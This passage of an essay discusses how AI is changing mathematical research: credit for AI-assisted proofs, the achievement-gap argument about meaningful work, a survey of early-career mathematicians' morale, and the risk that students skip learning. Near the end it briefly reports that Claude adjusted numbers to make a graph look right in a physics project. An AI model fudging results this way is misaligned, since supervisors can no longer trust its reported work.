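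Paying for research doesn't normally make anyone an author. The medical editors exclude people who only obtained the funding, and papers thank them in the acknowledgements instead. But money can buy the credit for finishing first. Buckmaster and Alpöge were still making their August proof readable when OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the larger problem. Mills asks what happens when a company that supplies researchers with tools can also outspend them in a race to the same result. If mathematicians gave more credit for the idea and less for finishing first, companies would gain less from such races. The million-dollar prize can't have been much of an incentive in this race, because OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it and estimates that it spent several times that amount on the proof.

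## What the work means to the people who do it

People can get credit for a result without feeling that they achieved anything. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a young mathematician describes a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs AI had discovered. The mathematician says the results were nice and the papers looked good on a CV, "but I am not proud of them".

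### The achievement-gap argument

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have a theory that would explain this. They argue that automation threatens meaningful work by creating *achievement gaps*, a claim that Scripter (2024) examines in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*. The argument has four steps:

1. Achieving things is an important part of what makes work meaningful.
2. The size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how far the person brought it about by more than luck, what it cost them in effort and training, and whether they did it freely.
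3. Automation tends to leave people with less valuable tasks, ask less of them, and weaken the connection between what they do and what comes out.
4. So people achieve less at work, even if they keep their jobs and the results are better than before.

Someone who wins a fortune in the lottery hasn't achieved it, because they won by luck, even though they had to buy the ticket. The effort behind an achievement can come long before the result. A professional runner may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but only after years of training. Pointless effort doesn't count, since writing out a proof with the wrong hand is harder but no more impressive.

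Danaher and Nyholm think that people who plan and supervise work lose less than those who maintain the machines or follow instructions from them, but supervisors can lose too. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its designers achieved a great deal by building it, but they couldn't claim credit for its individual moves because the program had developed its own strategies.

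### How much a director can achieve

By this standard, typing "keep going" is hardly an achievement. It takes no skill and very little time, and whether it leads to a theorem depends on the model. Jarred Sumner achieved a little more when he kept the zeta run going, because many people would have given up after 650 failed ideas, but it is easier to persist when a model is doing the work.

Schwartz's supervision of the physics paper easily meets the standard. Tracing the false formula to the jets took effort and expertise, so that was his achievement, though calculating the new jet function wasn't. Alpöge can likewise claim to have recognized Stepanov's method in OpenAI's argument, but Claude suggested how long to make the chain of theta lifts.

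The argument's third step underestimates the value of the tasks left to people. A director can contribute to work far more valuable than anything they could have produced alone. For example, a share in proving the Riemann hypothesis may be a greater achievement than proving an ordinary theorem alone. Scripter distinguishes the weak claim that achievement gaps may appear from a stronger version of the thesis, and the weak claim could be true even if people achieved more overall.

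But those gains may go to only a few people. Only one team can be the first to prove a theorem, and someone with good models can attempt many more problems than a mathematician working alone. One respondent to a survey by Brandenberger and colleagues was disappointed that there are many problems "I'll never have the chance to be the one to solve".

Better models also reduce what a director can achieve by checking. A physicist may need a day and a lot of skill to find an error, but that work makes no difference if the model would have found the error a minute later.

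### Loss and delight

Alpöge felt both loss and delight when the Riemann hypothesis was proved. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, he says it is natural to feel that the proof is an end, and for him it was also "a loss of a principal guiding light". But what he saw along the way amazed him so much that he believes the proof is the beginning of something far greater across science. He writes that he and Claude "had a great time together", and that near the end Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled".

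He works for the company that makes Claude, so readers might discount some of his enthusiasm. Still, he seems to have been most delighted by the part of the work he contributed least to. The achievement-gap argument can't explain this pleasure, which is closer to what people feel when they read someone else's beautiful proof. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre, speaking on his 100th birthday in September, preferred to talk about the pleasure of watching mathematics move forward rather than that of discovery.

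Some younger mathematicians feel the same way. One told Brandenberger and colleagues, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another had used AI to answer a few research questions and was excited to understand the solutions, but missed struggling with a problem, which had been fun and led to deep understanding.

In an interview that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao said that mathematics is moving into an industrial era of much larger projects. He found "something romantic" in the heroic age that is ending, when Andrew Wiles could spend seven years in an attic on Fermat's Last Theorem. McBurnett notes that physics and biology made this change generations ago, with projects that had thousands of authors. People in those projects could still be proud of their part, but they shared the work with other people, and nobody expected a machine to take over their part next.

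Gallagher (2026), the head of the French Mathematical Society, is more troubled. In *Slow Maths*, she writes that for a long time she had "the ideal job", as a teacher and a contributor to a collective adventure. She compares the use of AI, which universities sometimes supply without limit, to doping. Doping is a problem in sport because it spoils a contest, so the comparison holds only to the extent that mathematics is also a contest. Gallagher thinks mathematics had already become too competitive before AI, with its heroes, prizes and race to publish.

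Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026), in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, suggest that if mathematicians can't value their work apart from producing results and showing ability, part of the problem may be how they think of the work. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, tells his colleagues not to be sad, because solving problems doesn't exhaust a subject. Even if OpenAI had solved every problem in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures in number theory, that would no more have finished the field than the periodic table finished chemistry.

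In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a senior mathematician calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone late in a long career. It has helped with new theorems, software, teaching notes and proofreading exams. The post also warns that mathematicians need to protect some things before AI irreversibly destroys them.

People like to delegate the dull parts of a job, but they don't always get to choose which parts they give up. The particle physicist Rikab Gambhir jokes about this in *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026), where a physicist with free tokens can finally spend his time publishing papers "instead of doing physics".

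### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, graduate students at MIT, ran their survey from 17 September to 8 October 2026. In total, 268 people at nearly 60 institutions responded, about 85 percent of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. The table adds figures from the survey's charts, as reported in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*.

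| Subject of the question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | 69.9% lower | about 9% higher |
| Getting a post that can become permanent | 76% harder because of AI | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less because of AI | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

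According to Radar Digital, 76.5 percent would also be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on.

The 69.9 percent figure is the share of people whose chances fell and doesn't show how far they fell. Someone who went from 90 to 85 percent counts as much as someone who went from 90 to 10. The question also asked what respondents expected to do, and many may stay.

The sample isn't representative either. Brandenberger and colleagues asked people they knew at other universities to forward the survey, and it also spread through group chats, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. If only half of all young mathematicians had become less likely to stay, but they were 2.3 times as likely as the others to fill in the survey, they would make up 70 percent of respondents. The researchers describe the survey as an informal temperature check.

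AI may not be the only cause. The question about staying in mathematics didn't mention AI, although the rest of the survey was obviously about it. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after major changes to US science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. Most of the mathematicians were in the US too, and one mentioned an already depressing job market. But the funding changes came more than a year before the mathematicians' survey, so they don't easily explain a drop over a couple of months.

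Nearly all the answers also came in before OpenAI's release of 6 October, and all of them before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mood may be quite different now.

The written comments help explain why so many respondents dislike working with AI. Brandenberger and colleagues printed a random half of them rather than picking the most dramatic. One respondent felt insulted when professors handed over AI-generated proofs to check, because this turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Another writes code dozens of times faster with AI but finds it depressing to lose control of the details. A third gets stuck much less often but has missed obvious observations that the model didn't suggest, because "if you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th".

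The first of these comments gives a reason to doubt that checking will keep people happy at work. The respondent hadn't chosen the problem or the method, and seems to have resented being given only the last step, even though checking takes skill and, by the achievement-gap argument, can be a real achievement.

### Experiments on motivation

Experiments in other kinds of work suggest that it matters which steps people keep. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compares ways of dividing writing tasks between people and AI. Several saved time, but people who took a passive role in the early creative stage could be less satisfied and produce worse work. The passive role may have hurt better writers more.

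*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* summarizes earlier research in which employees found work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. Someone who chooses the problem and steers the AI's work on it meets these conditions, unlike someone who receives a finished proof to check.

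Motivation can also fall after people stop using AI. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported four online experiments in *Scientific Reports*, with more than 3,500 participants. People did a short work task, such as writing an email or thinking up ideas, either with AI or alone, and then did a different task without AI. Those who had used AI did better on the first task, but the advantage didn't carry over to the second. Once they were working alone, they felt more in control, but their motivation fell by about 11 percent on average and their boredom rose by about 20 percent.

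These tasks took minutes and meant little to the participants, so the experiments can't show how someone feels after directing research for a year. The experiments are more relevant to students, who may use AI for one problem and then have to do the next without it.

### The apprenticeship problem

Schwartz could supervise Claude because he had done similar calculations himself. If students hand such calculations to AI from the start, there may be nobody to replace him as a supervisor.

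Ergosphere uses two imaginary doctoral students in astrophysics, Alice and Bob, to illustrate the problem. Their supervisor gives each of them a project that would take an expert a month or two and a student about a year. Alice reads the papers with a pencil in hand and gets stuck repeatedly. Bob has an agent summarize the papers, fix his code and write the article. After a year, each has one decent publication, and a hiring committee that counts papers can't tell them apart, but only Alice can look at a graph and see that something is wrong.

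Schwartz calls this kind of routine labour "grunt work" and points out that models can remove it. Ergosphere agrees but argues that beginners need it, partly because nobody knows in advance which tedious task they will learn something important from. People in the astrophysicist's own group use agents regularly and get solid results, but they learned to do the work before they had the tools.

Alice and Bob are invented, so they aren't evidence, but some of the survey comments sound like Bob's side of the story. One respondent sometimes asks AI to explain an argument step by step instead of working through it, finds it harder to struggle with the next one, and feels that this "is making me stupider". Another compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks that you can cross safely without ever having touched the rock in the valley or knowing why the bridge had to be built there.

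Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published better evidence in 2025, from an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse in an exam without AI. A second group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did 127 percent better on the practice problems and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot.

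School exercises are very different from doctoral research, but both groups used the same underlying model, and the outcome depended on whether it let students skip the thinking. Used differently, a model can help a student learn. The survey respondent now understands papers much faster because they can get questions answered without waiting to meet with an adviser.

Until models can be left alone with a project of several months, someone has to know what a correct answer should look like. Some people nonetheless think the old skills won't be needed. Scientists stopped looking up logarithms in printed tables without forgetting how to do science, and a survey respondent points out that calculators never stopped people who wanted to understand mathematics. This is a good reason not to preserve every tedious exercise. But in Schwartz's project, Claude adjusted the numbers to make a graph look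 right, which a working calculator doesn't do.

Supervisors could try to teach that skill directly. They might give a student a draft like Schwartz's, with the factorization formula still wrong, and ask them to find the mistake. A student could go through ten such drafts in the time it takes to write one paper. The exercise might not work as well as writing a paper, because a student who knows there is a mistake has an easier job than Schwartz had, but it would be simple to test on new students.

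Students also have little incentive to learn the slow way. Ergosphere points out that an agent might let Bob publish three papers instead of one, and early publications affect who gets the next job. One doctoral student in the survey avoids AI in order to learn, and sees others who use it publish more.

Universities face a similar temptation. Another respondent imagines an administrator who can give a professor 2,000 worth of tokens or pay a postdoc 40,000 a year. If the university only wants papers, the tokens look like the better deal. But the postdoc's salary also paid for training a researcher who could later supervise others, and the tokens don't. If papers get much cheaper, universities will have to decide whether to pay for that training by itself.

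Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, considers training a new generation of scientists one of the conditions for a golden age. In the dark age he describes, independent human research suffers while scientific output rises spectacularly at first, so anyone who measured only output would notice the problem too late.

One respondent suggests avoiding this by giving doctoral students problems that would make good projects, even if ChatGPT could solve them. The respondent's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could easily do them now, but back then they led to a research project and a mentor for the rest of the PhD.
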